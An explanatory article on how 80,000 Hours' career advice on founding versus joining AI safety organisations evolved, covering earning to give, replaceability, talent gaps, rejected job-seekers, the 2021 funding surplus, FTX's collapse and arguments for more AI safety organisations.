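# How 80,000 Hours' advice on founding AI safety organisations versus joining them has changed

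## What 80,000 Hours does, and what it said about founding and joining before 2015

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that advises people on using their careers to tackle large global problems. Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill founded it in Oxford in 2011, and its name refers to the number of hours in a typical career (40 years of 50 weeks of 40 hours). It is part of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and carry out the most effective ways of doing good. 80,000 Hours publishes free guides and reviews of career paths, makes a podcast and documentary-style videos, advises people one to one, and runs a job board, a curated public list of vacancies. Most of its money comes from one philanthropic foundation, Coefficient Giving.

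By early 2026 the organisation counted more than 10 million readers and had advised over 7,500 people individually. Over 3,000 people had told it that they had significantly changed their career plans because of it. Those are people's own reports, and earlier figures of this kind turned out to be too high. 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes* records that Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, followed up some of the largest career changes in the 2018 evaluation and estimated that 80,000 Hours had overstated its effect by a factor of two.

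Even at half the size, that is a lot of influence over a small field. AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophic harm, is the field 80,000 Hours now cares about most. It has ranked risks from AI as its top problem since 2016 and has focused most of its effort on them since early 2025. Someone who takes its advice and wants to work on AI safety can found a new organisation or join an existing one as an employee. 80,000 Hours first wrote about that choice for all causes at once and barely mentioned AI safety.

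### Earning to give

In its early years, 80,000 Hours was best known for recommending earning to give rather than founding or joining organisations. 80,000 Hours' *Earning to give* defines this as taking a better-paid job than you otherwise would, in work that does no harm, and donating much of the extra income to organisations working on pressing problems.

The idea was there from the first lecture, in February 2011. In an oral history that 80,000 Hours recorded in 2022, Todd recalled that MacAskill opened with the case for earning to give. Todd then spoke about research, policy and advocacy, which he said could do even more good, but by his account nobody remembered that part. Perhaps six of the 20 to 25 people in the room later changed their careers completely, and several of them helped to start the organisation that summer. In November 2011 the group told the press that a banker who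 gives money away might do more good than a doctor or a charity worker.

*Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2013) set out the philosophical version of the argument. MacAskill imagined a graduate, Sophie, who can work for a charity on $50,000 a year or take a job paying $150,000 and donate two thirds of it. Her donations would pay for two charity workers. She could give to the best charity she knew of, rather than work for whichever one hired her, and could redirect the money if she changed her mind about which cause mattered most. If she turned down the charity job, someone else would do it, but nobody else would make her donations. MacAskill calculated that two workers, each at a charity ten times as cost-effective, would do twenty times as much good. He doubled that because half of what Sophie would have achieved in the charity job would have happened anyway,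 and concluded that a typical graduate could do 40 times as much good by donating.

He called those figures conservative, but they are guesses, and most of the 40 comes from the tenfold gap between charities. That gap would not apply to a graduate who could get a job at one of the best charities, so the 40 would fall to four. The argument is therefore much weaker against joining a carefully chosen organisation than against charity work in general.

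80,000 Hours later retreated from its emphasis on earning to give. In a July 2015 post (80,000 Hours, 2015), MacAskill wrote that the organisation had led with the idea "very heavily as a marketing strategy" and had once believed that a large proportion of people should earn to give for the long term. He and three other staff members estimated what share of altruistic graduates with every path open to them should now plan to do so, and their answers ranged from 10% to 20%. He listed both entrepreneurship and direct work for valuable organisations among the better options for everyone else, partly because EA organisations by then reported being shorter of people than of money.

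### Two strategies side by side

The 80,000 Hours site had a short page on founding and another on joining, both by Todd. In *The entrepreneur*, he advised people with the potential for it to found effective nonprofits, or innovative companies whose benefits reach beyond their customers. He argued mainly that the world has too few founders. New organisations usually involve innovations that other people can copy, so founders capture only part of the value they create. Most new organisations also fail, which deters people who mainly want status. Both effects leave good opportunities for people who care more about the result than the reward. Founding also builds career capital (the skills, connections, reputation and savings that help someone have more impact later), because founders learn fast and other employers want what they learn.

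As evidence, Todd cited the success of Elon Musk and of the founders of two global health charities, SCI and the Against Malaria Foundation. He warned that founding was risky but gave no failure rate, which can't be estimated from successes alone. A general shortage of founders also doesn't show that any particular reader would do more good as a founder than as an employee.

80,000 Hours' *The effective worker* also based its case for joining an organisation on a shortage of particular kinds of staff. Todd's example was GiveWell, a charity evaluator that struggled to find people able to do its research, so someone who could do it might have an outsized impact there. He warned that many organisations with a social purpose achieve little, which makes the choice of employer matter a great deal, and that even an excellent employer may have no great need for what a given applicant can offer. He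 advised readers to ask whether the organisation was likely to be especially effective, whether it trained people well, whether it had a special need for their skills, and whether they wanted to stay in the sector. 80,000 Hours had not yet formally reviewed any employers, though Todd singled out GiveWell as particularly attractive.

Neither page mentions AI. For more detail on founding, Todd sent readers to profiles on technology startups and on nonprofits working on global poverty.

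*7 strategies for having an impact with your career* listed founding and joining organisations in a group of five strategies, alongside philanthropy, research and advocacy, and ranked neither above the other. 80,000 Hours advised readers to choose among the five by personal fit, meaning how likely they were to excel at the work. It cautioned that "good entrepreneurs are rare", but gave no similar caution about joining. It also said it was much less sure which strategies were best, and for whom, than that all of them were worth considering.

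The two pages almost certainly date from September 2014. 80,000 Hours' feed of narrated articles lists both Todd's *The entrepreneur* (2014) and Todd's *The effective worker* (2014) as first published on 24 September 2014. That fits 80,000 Hours' *Review of program performance May 2015* (2015), according to which the site had only a blog and one static page in March 2014 and released its online guide that September. The 80,000 Hours topic archive differs slightly, dating an updated version of the founding page to August. The pairing is older than the pages. From 2011 the organisation used a list of five types of career, including the "improver" and the "innovator", which look like earlier names for the effective worker and the entrepreneur.

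### Replaceability and opportunity cost

Comparing founding with joining means estimating what would have happened otherwise. For someone thinking of joining, that depends mostly on replaceability, the extent to which someone else would have done the job about as well. An early 80,000 Hours post, *Just what is making a difference*, argued that careers people think of as ethical are so competitive that the runner-up will be nearly as good, and so for most people the difference made by taking such a job is "almost zero". It advised readers to do something that would not have happened otherwise. Taken literally, that advice counts heavily against joining and seems to favour founding, since a new organisation is a clear case of something that might not otherwise exist.

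But founding also has an opportunity cost, which is easier to miss: the value of what the new organisation's money and staff would have done elsewhere. This cost mostly cancels out when an employer chooses between two candidates, because the salary is roughly the same either way, but it doesn't cancel out for a founder. 80,000 Hours applies similar reasoning to charity fundraisers in a later article, *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good*. Total giving stays at a roughly constant share of national income, so £1,000 raised for one charity would probably have gone to another eventually, and the fundraiser does good only if the first charity is better. The article also warns that founders can be replaceable too, since a new project can stop somebody else from setting up a better version of it.

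An invented example shows how the two considerations work. Suppose a person would produce 100 units of good in a certain job, and the next-best candidate would produce 90. Joining then adds 10. Suppose the same person could instead found an organisation with a 10% chance of producing 500 units and a 90% chance of producing nothing, using money and staff that would have produced 30 units elsewhere. The organisation produces 50 on average, so founding adds 20, twice as much as joining. If the chance of success is 5%, the average falls to 25, which is 5 less than the money and staff would have produced elsewhere, even though the organisation might still succeed.

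The first two rows below are those cases, and the other two change one more number each.

| Chance that the new organisation succeeds | Next-best candidate produces | Money and staff would have produced | Joining adds | Founding adds, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| 5% | 90 | 30 | 10 | −5 |
| 10% | 50 | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| 5% | 90 | 10 | 10 | 15 |

With the original figures, founding does some good once the chance of success passes 6%, and it beats joining once the chance passes 8%. Hardly anyone can estimate their own odds that finely. In the third row, the founder's prospects are unchanged but the runner-up for the job is weaker, so joining comes out well ahead. In the last row, the money and staff would otherwise have done little, so founding is worth trying even with a low chance of success. Whether founding beats joining therefore depends on the odds of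 success, the gap between the candidates for the job, and what the money and staff would otherwise have done.

The example also leaves out what the runner-up does next. If the runner-up takes another job and does 5 units more good there than the person who would otherwise have had it, joining adds 15 instead of 10. The example assumes, too, that failure does no harm beyond using up resources, but a bad project can damage the field around it.

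### The later caution about replaceability

By July 2015 Todd thought people were relying too heavily on the replaceability argument. In 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), he still accepted the core of it. For example, a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations saves fewer than 100 additional lives, because another surgeon would probably have taken the post. But this doesn't show how much smaller the true impact is, and a large impact would still be large if it were half what it seems.

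Todd gave three reasons why the discount might be modest. First, the employer may fail to find anyone else at the same salary, in which case the runner-up's 90 in the invented example becomes zero. Second, even if the employer does find someone, the person with the offer was the top candidate and may be much better than the next. Third, the runner-up is free to do good somewhere else. He offered no measurements for any of these, and for the second he relied on organisations that said they found hiring very hard.

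Replaceability should still worry job-seekers who would do the job worse than whoever they displace, because they can have no impact, or a negative one, even while seeming to do good. It also matters in professions where close study has found a large effect, as 80,000 Hours' research on doctors had. A strong candidate for a skilled job at an effective organisation has much less reason to worry. Todd suggested that candidates ask the employer what it would do if it could not hire them. Failing that, he advised choosing by personal fit, career capital and the quality of the organisation's work, which can be judged without guessing who else applied.

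Todd also rejected using the argument to excuse harmful work. MacAskill's 2013 paper had defended a version of this use. In its example, if Sophie turns down an engineering job at a petrochemical company, someone else will take it, so by accepting she makes others worse off only if this leads to more emissions than her replacement would have caused. Todd answered that most moral theories outside consequentialism forbid harming someone even when another person is about to do the same harm. He added that harmful work can damage a person's character and reputation and encourage others to follow.

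Todd ended the post by apologising for not correcting the early, simplified version sooner. He feared it had discouraged some people too much from taking jobs at high-impact organisations, including 80,000 Hours, but did not estimate how many. He also pointed out that replaceability had never played a big part in the online career guide, and the 2014 page on joining supports this. There, Todd told readers to look for employers short of their particular skills, and such an employer has no runner-up who is nearly as good.

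Five years later, he put a rough number on the discount in a podcast, *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020). His impression from hiring rounds, which he did not base on a study, was that the top candidate might well have twice the impact of the next, so replaceability would at worst halve the value of taking the job. Hundreds of applications did not mean that the best two applicants were equally good. If ability varies as widely as he believed, the gaps are largest at the very top. This is reassuring mainly for the person who gets the offer, since it implies that the employer lost little by turning the other applicants down.

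## Talent gaps and the readers who could not get hired, 2015 to 2019

In November 2015, Todd argued in 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* that effective altruists were paying too much attention to money and too little to people. The article was about the whole movement, and AI safety was one cause among several. He said a cause has a talent gap when one more paid worker with a particular skill would achieve much more than extra funding equal to that worker's salary. He suggested asking a cause's leaders how they would trade money against hires. When 80,000 Hours asked four professors of biomedical research what an especially good researcher was worth to them, the lowest answer was around £100,000 a year, and two named figures in the millions.

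*Talent vs. funding constraints*, a page on the EA Forum (the movement's main discussion site), illustrates the difference with two ten-person organisations that both want to grow. One has $5 million a year and has searched for a year without finding anyone suitable. The other has less than $1 million and several suitable applicants, but can't afford to hire them.

Todd thought the first situation was becoming the norm. Many people who were earning to give had only just started their careers, and he expected their donations to grow about tenfold within a couple of years. Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, was granting tens of millions of dollars a year but might eventually give away $8 billion. Spending that over 40 years, at a 5% return, would mean giving about $600 million a year. Todd knew of nothing that would increase the number of capable workers nearly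 as fast.

### What Todd asked for in each cause

| Cause | What Todd thought was scarcer | People he wanted |
|---|---|---|
| International development | People, at least as much as money | Charity founders, logistics specialists, development economists |
| AI safety | People | Researchers, and managers and operations staff for research institutes |
| Building the EA movement | People | Leaders with a good plan |
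| Humanitarian migration | People | Someone to set up a credible organisation |
| Biomedical research | People | Outstanding researchers |
| Ending factory farming | Money | Leaders, and researchers and entrepreneurs working on alternatives to animal products |

Todd asked for founders in several causes, but for AI safety he asked only for staff. Two institutes that already existed, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, had just raised large grants, and Todd thought they might not find enough talented researchers to fill their posts. Elon Musk had given $10 million for safety research, and Open Philanthropy had added $1 million, the amount it thought was needed to fund the remaining good proposals. Todd knew of other donors, some of them billionaires, who wanted to fund safety researchers but thought there were too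 few good ones.

Higher salaries would not help much, he argued, because the skills took years to learn and few people were interested. In a footnote he added that ordinary computer scientists with no interest in the risks would be hard to supervise, since an employer could barely tell from day to day whether they were making progress. He also mentioned funders who doubted that the research could succeed and needed somebody to show that progress was possible. AI safety therefore needed a small number of people who could do original research on a problem few had studied, which the word "talent" described only loosely.

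Todd did want more founders in general. He wrote that talent gaps tend to appear where a cause needs leadership and has no organisations yet for donors to fund. He also cited a survey in which Tyler Alterman and Roxanne Heston asked 15 leaders of EA organisations what skills they lacked. Their immediate needs included AI safety researchers, managers and operations staff. When asked about the near future, the leaders mentioned people able to launch new projects.

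### The surveys and the first objections

80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports the movement's groups and events, surveyed EA organisations in 2017, 2018 and 2019. According to *Is EA bottlenecked*, a blog post by an outside reader, the organisations said on average in all three years that they were held back more by a lack of talent than of funding. In 2019 they rated the talent constraint at 3 out of 5, which does not suggest a severe shortage, and the funding constraint at 1.

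The surveys also asked what recent hires were worth, and the organisations said they would pay a great deal to keep them. Many readers took this to mean that the organisations urgently wanted more staff. But an employer only has to pay a salary to keep a good employee, while hiring another also means running a hiring round, waiting months and risking a bad choice. Suppose a researcher is worth $1 million a year to an organisation with three managers. If recruiting and training a second researcher would take up most of the managers' time, the organisation may sensibly decide not to advertise the job. 80,000 Hours published a separate post on why employers that valued their last hire so highly weren't hiring faster.

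One early objection was that employers might be paying too little. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Talent constraints vs funding constraints*, an online guide to the movement's ideas, attributes this to Vipul Naik. 80,000 Hours later replied that if an organisation with ten equally paid staff has to offer 10% more to attract an eleventh, and raises everyone else's pay to be fair, the new person costs about twice the old salary. This makes pay rises expensive, but an organisation that really valued a hire at many times the salary could still afford to raise pay.

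*EA doesn't have a talent gap*, a post discussed on the EA Forum in May 2018, argued that the need for talent differed by cause. For two causes, its conclusions were nearly the reverse of Todd's. It argued that earning to give was a very good choice for someone focused on poverty, and that people who cared most about animals might do better to offer their skills. A commenter objected that the whole debate was about organisations with an EA label, which did only a small part of the work of doing good.

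### The correction of November 2018

80,000 Hours accepted much of this in *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’*, published in November 2018. It listed nine misconceptions about the term and said it was partly to blame for them.

The first was that a cause could be short of talent in general. Work on AI, for example, was short of four kinds of people:

- machine learning researchers who understood AI safety, especially those able to define new lines of research
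- operations specialists able to run academic institutes or nonprofits with fewer than 50 staff
- strategy and policy researchers who could make sense of questions nobody had yet framed clearly
- people with the expertise and standing to work in influential government posts

The list still did not include founders, although someone who can run a small nonprofit has much of what a founder needs. 80,000 Hours also pointed out that talent gaps often arise because the need is very specific. A gap can therefore be a sign that most people, however able, will struggle to contribute.

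Another misconception, that a shortage made it easy to get a job, mattered even more to applicants. 80,000 Hours estimated that organisations typically accept between 1% and 10% of applicants. One that was three times as keen to hire as usual would still accept only 3% to 30%, so most people would be turned down. 80,000 Hours advised readers to try for such jobs without committing much to the attempt, and to keep a good backup plan. It also reported that some posts that would have been hard to fill two years earlier now drew so many good applicants that employers couldn't tell the best ones apart. The old worry about replaceability was justified again for those posts.

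Some organisations in the 2018 survey said they lacked neither money nor skills. 80,000 Hours suggested that they might be short of management capacity or of ideas about what to do next. This matters for the choice between founding and joining, because an organisation with no spare managers can't make much use of another junior employee. Someone who can manage people could help by joining such an organisation or by starting a new one, but a new organisation has to find managers too.

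80,000 Hours also stressed that the movement's own nonprofits were not the main alternative to earning to give. Government, universities and companies could employ far more people, and the survey respondents had rated policy work highly.

The correction didn't reach everyone who had read the original. In April 2019, nearly three and a half years after publishing Todd's 2015 article, 80,000 Hours added a warning at the top that it might mislead anyone who didn't also read the clarifications. The reader who had looked at the surveys doubted that much had changed. That reader's March 2020 EA Forum post, *A naive analysis on if EA is Talent constrained*, traced the message through a series of 80,000 Hours articles, including one from June 2017 titled "The world desperately needs AI strategists". As late as October 2019, 80,000 Hours still named researchers and operations staff as the bottleneck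 in global priorities research. This was consistent with the correction, which called for specific skills, but a hopeful applicant could easily miss the distinction.

### Twenty applications

In late February 2019, a medical graduate wrote a pseudonymous EA Forum post, *After one year of applying for EA jobs*, about what following this advice had been like. The graduate had applied for 20 positions in 12 months without an offer. They had ranked 16th out of about 6,000 German medical students and published eight peer-reviewed papers while studying.

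The positions were in work on the long-term future, building the EA movement, or supporting other organisations, and only a few had to do with AI. One was as a project manager for the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of FHI. The author listed the time spent on every application:

| Application | How it ended | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| FHI research scholars programme | Rejected after the second work test | 50 |
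| Open Philanthropy biosecurity grant | No grant | 40 |
| Chief of staff to William MacAskill | No offer after a two-day trial | 32 |
| Head of research operations, Global Priorities Institute | No offer after an in-person trial | 32 |
| Open Philanthropy research analyst | Rejected after a work test | 22 |
| The 15 others | No offer, or the applicant withdrew | about 120 |

This came to seven or eight weeks of full-time work, and the author guessed that searching for jobs and sorting out visa questions would double it. The author was paid for some of the time in four of the 20 processes. The rejections also did emotional damage. The author felt the movement had told them "Not you", and that its desperate need was only for capable people.

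The author's lack of offers is less surprising than the story makes it seem. Three months earlier, 80,000 Hours had published a range of 1% to 10% for an applicant's chance of getting an offer from each application. The author withdrew from three processes, which leaves 17. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of getting no offers from 17 applications is about 17% at the top of that range and 84% at the bottom. A strong candidate should beat the average, but this one was competing with other strong candidates.

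The author explained in the comments that they had kept going because they believed EA organisations were very short of talent and a job would be easy to get. They partly blamed themselves for this belief, but they had read most of 80,000 Hours' advice and spoken to dozens of people, and the advice was encouraging. Six of the ten knowledgeable people they consulted thought the research analyst job at Open Philanthropy was their best option. More than one person urged them to apply to be its chief operating officer, a job that went to the head of operations from Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. 80,000 Hours emailed them about jobs at EA organisations but never about one in biosecurity, which was among their best alternatives.

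Other readers described similar experiences. One recent graduate had made more than 20 unsuccessful applications in seven months, and said this had worsened their depression and anxiety. Two commenters who did get jobs reported spending roughly 100 and 70 hours on applications. The second figure excludes a paid trial of a week and a half. One of them said savings and supportive parents had made the search possible, so the process may also have screened out people without money.

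The man who ran Open Philanthropy's 2018 hiring round for research analysts replied that it had turned away many applicants with impressive records. He wrote that one lesson of the round was that "the base of talent out there is strong" and that Open Philanthropy was poor at putting it to use. He also thought its tests probably rejected many people who would have done the job well. This suggests that in early 2019 some employers lacked ways to select, train and manage people more than they lacked people worth hiring.

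### Too few people to vet projects, or too little structure

If existing organisations couldn't hire these applicants, new ones might. One commenter on the job-seeker's post said they could name five or even ten young EA charities that would use extra money to create jobs straight away. *EA is vetting-constrained*, posted on 9 March 2019 and anonymous at first, built on the same observation and argued that the movement lacked grantmakers with time to work out which new organisations deserved money. The movement had billions of dollars and plenty of talented people looking for work, and the post estimated that 10 to 20 budding organisations wanted to bring the two together. Its writer knew at least five of the founders personally.

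The evidence came from two startups. A funder that rejected one of them after an interview said it lacked the expertise to judge the project and so relied heavily on references. The other startup approached at least four funders. Three deferred to the fourth, which put off its decision from November to December, then until after the holidays, and had still not replied. The writer also quoted 80,000 Hours, which had blamed the lack of projects ready for funding on shortages of leaders able to run projects, "especially to found non-profits", and of grantmakers able to vet them. So by then 80,000 Hours was asking for founders in its top problem areas, which included AI.

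Grantmakers only partly agreed. The manager of a fund for projects that build the EA movement had received fewer applications than expected and had time to consider more. The fund had supported perhaps a quarter of the applications and judged about half clearly too weak. The manager thought potential founders needed mentoring and active encouragement, and said a year later that the fund still received only about 12 applications per round. A grantmaker at Open Philanthropy said the easy grants had already been made and the remaining projects often needed someone to refine the idea, find a team or change the plan. The grantmaker also said that lowering the standard for funding would probably be bad for the world.

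These replies describe different funds, so they don't settle the matter, but they lead to different advice. If good projects are waiting for a funding decision, telling more people to found organisations will mostly lengthen the queue, and someone with good judgement might do more by joining a funder. If good projects are rare, the movement needs more founders, and experienced people to help them.

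Jan Kulveit, who organised the Czech EA community, commented that someone assessing a startup with plans for AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend) often has to consult specialists. Few people had the expertise and authority to give a final opinion, and they were busy with other work. They were also much the same people a new AI safety researcher would want as a supervisor, so founding an organisation didn't avoid the shortage of experts.

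Kulveit had published his own explanation of the problem, *What to do with people?* (Kulveit, 2019), three days before the vetting post. It began from a podcast interview in which Nick Beckstead, then a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, said that the movement had no scalable way to use large numbers of people. One of Beckstead's examples was AI strategy, which did not need 2,000 people. Kulveit thought the movement put too much effort into finding the single best person for the single most important job. He argued that applicants collectively spent years of work competing for some posts while nobody worked on less prominent problems.

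He proposed splitting large problems into smaller ones and building layers of groups to handle them. For instance, a research institute could pass lesser questions from its agenda to affiliated researchers. 80,000 Hours could write up what its advisers knew so that local group organisers could advise the many people it had no time to see. An unemployed applicant could find a neglected part of a field, such as research into whether EA conferences are useful, and start working on it.

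A commenter thought Kulveit could have put this more simply, by telling people to stop looking for a manager and start their own organisation, event or research project. The commenter reckoned that a hundred people wanted a manager for every one willing to manage. Kulveit was much more worried about a general call to go and do things than about people working out which structures were missing. Another commenter warned that failed attempts to build shared infrastructure make people less willing to join the next attempt.

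Kulveit's plan included founding, but mostly to fill gaps next to existing organisations. Founding also required management skills that most rejected applicants had not yet had a chance to learn. Later that month, *Request for comments EA projects evaluation platform*, a proposal on the EA Forum, argued that bad new projects could damage the whole movement's reputation, but that if good ones never started, the movement would also lose the leaders and managers they would have trained.

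### 80,000 Hours' reply to frustrated job-seekers

Howie Lempel of 80,000 Hours, speaking only for himself, replied to a comment on the job-seeker's post. The commenter had found applying for career coaching frustrating and wondered why an organisation so concerned about talent didn't hire more coaches. Lempel apologised for the confusion over talent gaps and repeated that the shortages were of very specific skills. He said 80,000 Hours prioritised coaching people who might excel in one of a few "priority paths". It wanted to add coaches that year, he said, but qualified ones were hard to hire because good candidates had other excellent options. He denied that the people it turned away were "wandering in the dark", saying that many were already on their way to high-impact careers. The commenter disagreed, having spent about a year on media advocacy before learning that 80,000 Hours had become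 less keen on it for the most pressing causes.

80,000 Hours gave a fuller defence in reply to *Towards Better EA Career Advice*, an EA Forum post by lexande from about the same period. The post argued that most people who followed the advice would end up on their backup plan, yet the site gave almost no concrete advice on what that plan should be. Many of lexande's friends felt demoralised after using the site.

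80,000 Hours said that it hated the idea of having this effect, though it also heard from people whom the advice had motivated, and didn't know which reaction was more common. It had chosen to concentrate on the skills most urgently needed for the most pressing problems, which meant working with fewer people, rather than give general advice to a large share of graduates who wanted to do good. It made this choice because those problems seemed to depend on a small number of people in key roles, and because nobody else was doing that work. For everyone else, it pointed to government jobs that didn't require a degree from a top university, and to donating.

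It did not suggest that people who couldn't find a job should start organisations. But Lexande and another commenter thought somebody could found a new organisation to give broad career advice if 80,000 Hours was no longer going to.

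## Founding as a recommended career, and the dispute over jobs at AI labs, 2020 to 2024

In the November 2020 podcast by Koehler and colleagues, two years after 80,000 Hours' correction about talent gaps, Todd said he wanted the organisation to stop calling problems "talent constrained" and to name the kinds of people each one lacked. He used AI safety as his example, saying that DeepMind, OpenAI and some nonprofits had money to hire more technical safety researchers and that anyone good enough could usually find a job. He still doubted that higher pay would quickly produce more of these researchers, and now added that people who cared about making AI safe chose much better research topics than people who merely found the field interesting.

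Todd also said that the EA movement as a whole had been short of money around 2012, then short of people in general once Open Philanthropy began making large grants. By 2020, he said, it lacked specialists, managers and organisations able to train newcomers, and a graduate with no special skills might find it harder to get a job than in 2016. Although Open Philanthropy had billions of dollars, it had recently given 12 people a trial and hired only five. Todd took this to mean that it still needed researchers who could start work with little training, though he allowed that a shortage of managers might be part of the reason.

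Donors with more money than good projects need people who can put the money to use. Todd named grantmakers, managers and entrepreneurs as such people, and said that somebody with an excellent plan for spending $10 million would probably be taken seriously. But he thought the surplus of money had shrunk since about 2016, because the number of people had been catching up.

### The funding surplus of 2021

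By July 2021, Todd had changed his mind. Writing for 80,000 Hours, he estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to EA causes, while the movement had only about 7,400 active members. The money had grown by about 37% a year since 2015, and membership by 10–20% a year between 2018 and 2020. Donors were spending about $420 million a year, roughly 1% of the total. Todd made most of these estimates off the top of his head and asked readers to treat them like notes from a podcast.

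He called the surplus a "funding overhang" and illustrated it with partly invented figures. He assumed that donors employed 30% of the movement's members at $100,000 each and could spend 2% of their money a year without depleting it.

| | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Committed money | $10 billion | $50 billion |
| People in the movement | 2,500 | 7,500 |
| Yearly cost of employing 30% of them | $75 million | $225 million |
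| Yearly amount donors can spend | $200 million | $1,000 million |
| Yearly surplus | $125 million | $775 million |

The number of people triples, but the surplus grows sixfold. Donors can also pay people outside the movement, such as academics, so the surplus isn't wasted. Todd thought paying outsiders had worked better in biosecurity, which already had its own experts, than in AI safety, which had no such community when the donors arrived.

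He concluded that the movement most needed people who could think of large projects, run them, or decide which ones to fund. The need was greatest in research and policy, and in causes such as AI and biosecurity. He would typically choose one more such person over a new donor giving $3 million a year, and often over one giving $10 million. These were his own guesses about unusually good candidates, and he said they depended heavily on how well the person suited the work.

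Founders also mattered to people who wanted to join an organisation, because a shortage of leaders limits the number of jobs. Each leader usually needs several researchers, operations staff or assistants. Todd counted 40 such vacancies on the job board over two months, which suggests about 240 a year. He guessed that about 1,000 people early in their careers were looking for such work.

In the comments, an entrepreneur wrote that some fellow entrepreneurs had left or avoided the movement because it seemed more interested in ideas than in doing things. Todd agreed that the culture might be somewhat biased against founders, and said he was especially keen to find people who could run projects costing over $100 million a year. Another commenter, who had co-founded several companies, doubted that ordinary startup founders would be suitable, saying that anyone starting an organisation to study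 AI safety would need the trust of senior people in the field and might have to begin in a junior research job to earn it.

Todd also recalled, with some uncertainty, that an incubator for organisations working on the long-term future had closed because there were too few potential founders, it was hard to find somebody to run it, and few ideas were ready to carry out.

### The case for becoming a founder

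80,000 Hours published a full career review of founding, *Founder of new projects tackling top problems*, in November 2021 and has since revised it. A later version with the same title recommends founding to people who are suited to it. The review covers all the problems 80,000 Hours considers most pressing, and mentions AI safety mainly as a field in which founders need specialist knowledge.

Its main argument is that ideas and money are more plentiful than people who can use them. Many ideas seem promising, but few people could carry them out, and donors would often give more if more projects met their standards. A founder with a good enough project can therefore raise millions of dollars fairly quickly, and 80,000 Hours says it has seen this happen.

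An organisation can also achieve far more than its founder could alone, and can carry on after the founder leaves. The review's example is Moderna, whose founders started a company in 2010 to make vaccines from RNA and were ready when COVID-19 arrived ten years later. With results that large, even a moderate chance of success can make founding one of the best options. That depends on the odds, which a single success chosen in hindsight can't show. The review gives no figure for them, though it tells readers to expect most projects to fail.

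80,000 Hours still counts career capital as a benefit of founding, even for founders who fail, but adds that many people learn more in a job with a mentor.

The conditions are demanding:

- **A real gap.** Other people have usually taken the most obvious ideas, so a founder needs some advantage over them, such as a discovery or years of expertise.
- **Motivation.** A new organisation probably takes 5 to 10 years to get going. Successful founders are typically obsessed with their idea, though 80,000 Hours has seen a strong commitment to a cause be enough.
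- **Knowledge of the field.** In AI safety or biosecurity, people can often gain the necessary knowledge and contacts in about a year if they make it their priority. More experience is better, and contacts help a founder avoid setting the field back by accident.
- **Beating the funders' bar.** Donors who want to do the most good compare each project with the others they could fund. Early estimates of cost-effectiveness tend to shrink under closer study, and small pilots usually do better than the full programme. The opportunity cost of the staff counts against a project too.

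Nonprofit founders also need good judgement, because they can't use sales figures to tell whether they are working on the wrong thing. These conditions weaken the claim that ideas are plentiful. Lists of possible projects are easy to find, but it is much harder to find a project that nobody has taken on and that is good enough for one capable person to obsess over for a decade.

80,000 Hours normally recommends that people without an idea get a job in the field first. The best choice is probably a generalist role at a small, successful and fast-growing organisation, where an employee can practise hiring, managing and handling money, and learn which problems nobody is dealing with. This advice treats joining as preparation for founding, and some evidence supports that order. The review cites a study of 2.7 million founders of US companies, whose average age was about 42. A founder aged 50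 was 1.8 times as likely as one aged 30 to build one of the fastest-growing companies. 80,000 Hours expects experience to matter in the same way for projects that aim to do good, but the study didn't cover nonprofits.

This advice is less useful to people whom the field's organisations have turned down. They could work at a technology startup, in applied research or in policy, or take 3 to 12 months off to test ideas if they can afford to. 80,000 Hours is less keen on starting an ordinary company just for practice, since that can take 5 to 10 years.

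People who do have an idea should start with a very small version of it, perhaps alongside their current job, and design that version to answer whatever question they must settle to get the next round of funding.

### After FTX

The surplus depended on a few fortunes. Todd's 2021 figures imply that about $18 billion of the $46 billion belonged to the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. He had warned that FTX's value could easily fall by 80%. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and prosecutors charged its chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, with fraud the next month. 80,000 Hours had featured Bankman-Fried as a good example of earning to give.

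80,000 Hours had recommended his foundation, the FTX Future Fund, both as an employer and as a source of grants. It announced in a 30 November note in *Regarding the collapse of FTX* (2022) that it had removed its links to the fund. Open Philanthropy warned in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* that it would have to be choosier about grants for work on the long-term future, which includes AI safety. More projects would be asking it for money, and its own capital had fallen along with Meta's share price.

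In *My updates after FTX*, written mostly in January 2023, Todd estimated that the movement had about a third of its former capital and that a project now had to be about twice as good to deserve funding. Founders with borderline projects could therefore no longer expect money. Todd also reported Open Philanthropy's estimate that about 45% of its recent grants in this area would not meet the new standard.

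In May, 80,000 Hours (2023) moved founding from its list of priority paths to a group called "high-impact but especially competitive", because funding had changed and because so many new projects had started recently that one more was probably less valuable. Neither reason was specific to AI safety. The second would have applied even if FTX had survived, and is roughly what one would expect if the earlier call for founders had worked.

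80,000 Hours revised its general advice at the same time. It told readers to limit the harm they might do before pursuing large benefits, added guidance on how well-meaning people make things worse, and wrote more about the drawbacks of ambition. This advice is relevant to founders, who usually have fewer colleagues and managers to stop them from doing harm. But in the later version of its review, 80,000 Hours still recommended founding and still argued that donors want more good projects.

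### Hobbhahn's case for more AI safety organisations

Four months after the downgrade, Marius Hobbhahn argued in *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023) that AI safety needed many more organisations. He had recently founded one, Apollo Research, and admitted that this made him biased. He agreed that it is normally wiser to join an existing organisation, find a mentor and help that organisation grow than to start a new one. But he thought AI safety was an exception because its employers were turning away too many good people.

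He guessed from Apollo's own hiring round and from rejections elsewhere that the field had 2 to 20 times as many capable candidates as places, though he had no solid method for this. The lower figure counted people who could contribute within a month, and the higher one counted people who could contribute within six months with decent mentors. The range mostly reflects how much training an employer is willing to provide, which supports his complaint that AI safety organisations had got used to hiring people who needed no training.

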